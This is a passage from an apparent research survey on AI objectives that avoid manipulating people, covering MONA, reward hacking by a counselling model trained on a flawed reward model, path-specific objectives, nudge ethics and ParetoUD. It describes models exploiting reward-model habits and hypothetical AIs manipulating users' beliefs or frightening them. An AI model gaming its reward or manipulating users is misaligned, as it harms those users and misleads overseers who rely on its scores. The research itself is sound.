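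MONA's drawback is that the AI can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. They didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. The experiments are also small, with only two steps in both language-model tasks. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

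### Longer conversations and the same bad habits

A developer could instead lengthen the horizon, hoping that bad behaviour would lower later scores, as clickbait does. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a language model that acts as a clinical counsellor and a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists.

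The counsellor was first trained on single replies. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The counsellor had picked up habits the reward model scored highly, such as asking several questions at once. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay".

The researchers then trained it on conversations with a simulated patient, in which it wrote up to four replies and received the average of their scores. The reward model's input now included the earlier replies, so repetition might have lowered the scores. But MindEval results again rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising, and some of the same habits reappeared. A longer horizon exposes harm only if the harm lowers a later score, and here the later scores came from the same flawed reward model.

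Correcting the reward model didn't solve the problem either. After the researchers retrained it with about 15,000 extra comparisons that favoured replies without the known habits, the counsellor learned mostly different habits that exploited it.

Adding penalties during training worked better. Every five training steps, another language model looked for new habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and a judge then penalised replies that showed them. In single-reply training, this raised the final MindEval result from 3.37 to 3.80 and prevented the decline in the longer conversations. The method can only penalise habits that have already appeared in the model's replies.

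## Can influence be forbidden, or allowed only where every version of the person agrees?

Under each target so far, an AI can sometimes raise its score by influencing people. A designer could instead rule influence out, however well it scores. The strictest way to do this is what Carroll and colleagues call *constrained real-time reward*. The AI maximises real-time reward, but it may only choose among policies that leave the person's natural evolution unchanged:

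maximise E[U_RT(ξ)] over policies π with P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

If Bob starts out natural, he would certainly have stayed natural, so the AI leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, he would have recovered after one step, so the AI has to let him recover and can't lock him in. Over three steps it does nothing and scores −100, 10 and 10, although showing him the content throughout would earn 300.

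However, the constraint often permits only inaction. Diana's trainer never nudges her, and the AI also does nothing in most of Carroll and colleagues' other examples. Real assistants would have the same problem, because θ includes beliefs and moods. An assistant that tells its user the train is late changes her beliefs, which breaks the rule unless she would have found out at the same moment anyway.

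The constraint also allows some influence that most people would want to forbid, such as tossing a coin to decide which view of the bypass to talk Omar into.

### Ignoring the gains from influence

A milder approach lets the AI affect people but gives it no credit for any gain that depends on the effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into a robust part and a *delicate* part. The delicate part is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for a designer to rank them at all.

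The designer picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop if the AI took it. The AI then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed that way, while everything else responds to the action as usual.

In the earlier example, the political post gets 8 clicks by making the user angry, but would get only 5 from a calm user. The apolitical post gets 6. If showing the apolitical post is the default, the AI scores both posts as if the user stayed calm. The political post then scores 5, so the AI shows the apolitical one.

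In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still adapts to changes it had no motive to cause.

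Here a designer could penalise pushing directly. The method is for cases where nobody can write the right penalty, such as a penalty for changing someone's politics.

If the whole cognitive state is delicate, the result is close to natural-shifts reward. Like that reward, it locks Bob in if the AI makes a new plan at every step.

### When side effects do the damage

The method removes only the AI's incentive to make the user angry. If the political post would get 8 clicks even from a calm user, the AI still shows it and angers the user as a side effect.

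The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. But they say this could fail, for instance if the content that best fits a user's present worldview also happens to radicalise them.

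They tested the method on the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues used, in which competition between learners sped up the drift in users' interests. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the feed, because winning loyalty through good service seemed acceptable. When comparing the learners, they replaced users' actual interests with one of three substitutes: the interests users started with, those they would have had after random recommendations, or a simple forecast.

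All three versions reduced the drift without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Some drift remained because simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed the same topics more often.

The experiment also helps explain why moving learners between copies of the environment had failed in this feed. Moving them slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift, but eventually made the recommendations more accurate, which increased the drift.

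Nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable, although a single counterexample can show that it isn't. The designer also needs a causal model of the user. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the effect the method requires, so the designer must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable.

### Asking people before and after

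Both approaches give up on helping people change in ways they would welcome. An alternative is to allow influence that the person approves of. Philosophers and economists have discussed this for *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, such as listing the healthier dishes first on a menu.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed the "as judged by themselves" test. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would afterwards judge that it made them better off, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and freedom from irrational habits of thought.

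Pettigrew explains that Sunstein and L. A. Paul later raised a difficulty with this test. The nudge may have produced the approval, as it might with Diana. According to Fabian and Dold's *Agentic preferences* (2022), several critics see this dependence of preferences on the nudge as a serious obstacle to nudging.

Pettigrew gives two examples in which the government nudges a man to adopt a child. The numbers measure how much each man values the two lives.

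| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a man who doesn't want to adopt a child is nudged into adopting and is delighted afterwards. The nudge passes if the criterion is whether he approves of the result, but he would also have been glad if he had remained child-free. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that this criterion is indeterminate for life-changing decisions like this one, because people might be happy either way.

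The natural fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the influence. This blocks the first nudge, since the man initially preferred to remain child-free. But it allows the second, because the unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times. Adopting takes him from a life he values at 120 or more to one he values at 12, and Pettigrew thinks he has no good reason to do it.

Pettigrew therefore keeps the two questions but has the person answer them with his weighted average of past, present and future selves. Suppose the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight before adopting. The unhappy parent's options are then worth

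parent: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

child-free: 120,

so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, the same weights give

parent: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

child-free: 12,

so this nudge passes. Pettigrew accepts the result, although he had introduced the case as one in which the nudge seems illegitimate. To block it, the man's present self would need about 97% of the weight.

Anyone applying the test would have to find out the person's weights. If the person hasn't settled on any, Pettigrew requires strong evidence of how they would set them. Whoever applies the test would also have to decide what counts as irrational. Someone who pays £140 a month into a pension may refuse to pay £200 because he cares very little about his retired self. Whether a nudge towards £200 passes can depend on whether caring so little is irrational or just his outlook. Pettigrew would nearly always judge this by the person's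 own view of rationality.

### Unambiguous desirability

Carroll and colleagues extend the before-and-after idea from single nudges to whole policies, and from two selves to every cognitive state the person could reach. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every reachable θ,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop),

where EU_θ is the expected total for the whole run by the scores of θ. No version of the person may rate the policy below inaction.

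Inaction always passes, so a second condition is needed to make the AI do something useful when it can. *ParetoUD* selects an unambiguously desirable policy that is Pareto-efficient among such policies, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is scored at least as high by every version of the person and higher by at least one.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who is undecided between becoming a cook and a teacher. An AI can encourage either career, and Taylor will come to prefer the one it encourages. All versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The numbers here are invented, and the leaflet is an extra option that leaves Taylor undecided.

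| | Do nothing | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching | Hand over a leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher favour different policies. But all three versions of the person prefer any of the AI's actions to inaction, so every action is unambiguously desirable. The leaflet isn't Pareto-efficient, because every version would rather be encouraged towards either career than be given the leaflet. ParetoUD therefore permits the AI to encourage cooking or teaching.

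The test never compares one version's scores with another's. Multiplying the teacher's row by a thousand therefore wouldn't affect it, though doing so could reverse the result of Pettigrew's average. But ParetoUD often doesn't determine which of the permitted policies to choose. An AI funded by a cookery school could push every undecided person towards cooking and still satisfy the rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later methods might share the gains fairly among a person's selves.

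In Bob's case, however, only inaction passes, because natural Bob prefers it to any policy that might show him the content. For the same reason, the AI never nudges Diana.

### Who gets a veto?

The rule also gives influenced Bob a veto, even if the AI never creates him. Suppose the AI could also recommend a good history podcast, which would not change natural Bob. He rates the podcast +20 and inaction +10. Influenced Bob thinks historians are part of the conspiracy, so he rates the podcast −200 and inaction −100. Because influenced Bob prefers inaction, the rule forbids recommending the podcast, and natural Bob misses something he would enjoy.

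If the designer removed the AI's ability to show conspiracy content, influenced Bob would no longer be reachable and the podcast would pass. Whether an action is allowed therefore depends partly on what else the AI is able to do. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a cognitive state is reachable if any policy gives it a nonzero probability, so a very flexible AI would face objections from some very strange versions of its user.

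A designer could exclude the versions that result from manipulation, but would then have to decide which influence is manipulation, a judgement the rule was supposed to avoid. A designer could also add versions the person could never become, such as an ideal self. Each addition makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy and Pareto efficiency easier, because a rival policy has to do at least as well on one more set of scores.

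Requiring unanimity also favours whatever counts as inaction. In the clickbait example, a trusting reader scores clickbait above news, and a disillusioned reader scores news higher. The disillusioned reader therefore vetoes clickbait if news is the default, but if clickbait is the default, the trusting reader vetoes news and the feed goes on disillusioning people. Similarly, if someone would join a cult when left alone, their future cult-member self can veto an AI's attempt to prevent it.

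Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, but argue that every other target they compare can leave a person worse off, as scored by some version of that person, than if the system had never existed. They suggest that if an AI can't do anything that every version of a person accepts, we should ask whether anyone should build it. This reply is reasonable for a new recommender system, but less convincing for a system already in use or when doing nothing lets a preventable harm continue.

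### Harm that every version accepts

Unanimous approval doesn't guarantee that the influence is good. Pettigrew's unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so if we treat the values in the table as scores, ParetoUD permits an AI to push him into adopting. ParetoUD uses each version's own scores, not Pettigrew's weighted average.

Music, by contrast, makes Ivan score everything higher, though both versions of him prefer silence. ParetoUD sensibly rules out music. But if Ivan's higher scores don't justify overriding his unanimous preference for silence, it is hard to argue that the unhappy parent's lower scores justify overriding the parent's unanimous preference for adopting. Someone who thinks the AI should respect Ivan's preference but protect the parent has to explain why only the parent's scores can be compared over time.

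ParetoUD has a different gap in the case of the man who wants to drink two units of water a day. Carroll and colleagues find that it permits the AI to frighten him into aiming for three, so that he actually drinks two. The anxious version of the man gives everything a low score, but he too would rather drink two units than one. No version objects to the fright, because none of the reward functions can score it.

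### Rules that compare policies

Neither constrained real-time reward nor ParetoUD can be applied by giving each trajectory a number and taking the average. Suppose we change the two 4s in Taylor's table to −4, so that the cook and the teacher each think the other career worse than being stuck. The teacher now vetoes encouraging cooking, and the cook vetoes encouraging teaching. But if the AI tosses a coin to decide which to encourage, both of them expect

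½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3,

and undecided Taylor still expects 5. The coin toss passes, although each of the two policies it mixes fails.

As in Omar's case, no utility function U(ξ) can rank the coin toss above both of those policies. Whichever way the coin lands, the record looks just like one from a forbidden policy, so someone checking the AI would need to know what else it might have done.

Carroll and colleagues show how to write ParetoUD as a single score to maximise, though it scores a policy rather than a trajectory. A policy gets one point for each version of the person that rates it at least as high as inaction, and another point if it is Pareto-efficient. They expect ParetoUD to be one of the harder targets to optimise.

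### Preferences about being influenced

A more direct remedy for the frightened water drinker would be to let people object to the influence itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing reward functions to score the change from one cognitive state to another. The score for a step would then have the form

R_θ(s, θₜ, a, s′, θₜ₊₁),

where θ is the judge and the person moves from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. The man could give a low score to any change that an AI brought about by frightening him, and still value drinking more.

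This works less well if the objection is only one term in the sum. The man who aims for two units scores drinking two one point higher per step than drinking one. If he subtracts 20 points once for being frightened, frightening him still raises the total over a long enough run. A preference against manipulation may therefore have to be a constraint, so that the AI can't outweigh the objection with gains elsewhere.

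Pettigrew points out that the "as judged by themselves" test can respect people who want to make their own choices, even bad ones, depending on what they are asked to judge. Someone may be glad that they chose the salad but not glad that somebody nudged them to choose it, so the test should cover the nudge as well as the choice.

An AI could change these preferences too. Carroll and colleagues describe a reply to this objection by David George, who bases a theory of welfare on second-order preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have. George argued in 2001 that first-order preferences are usually the ones that change. Even when second-order preferences also change, we can use them to judge the result as long as the two don't change together. The reply would help if Bob came to enjoy conspiracy content but still wished he didn't, but not if the feed also made him proud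 of enjoying it.

*Constructive Alignment* distinguishes a person's longer-term commitments from passing wants, and counts preferences about which motives should govern one's actions as commitments. An AI could satisfy a passing want while violating a commitment, so a designer following this approach would need to record the two separately. The paper also requires reflective endorsement, but this requirement would have the same weakness as the original test for nudges if designers asked for the endorsement only after the change.

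Collecting these preferences early would avoid that weakness in some cases. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food, she could also have told it not to talk her out of her worries about her health. The assistant would then have had to stop soothing her, regardless of whether her earlier or later self was right about the fast food.
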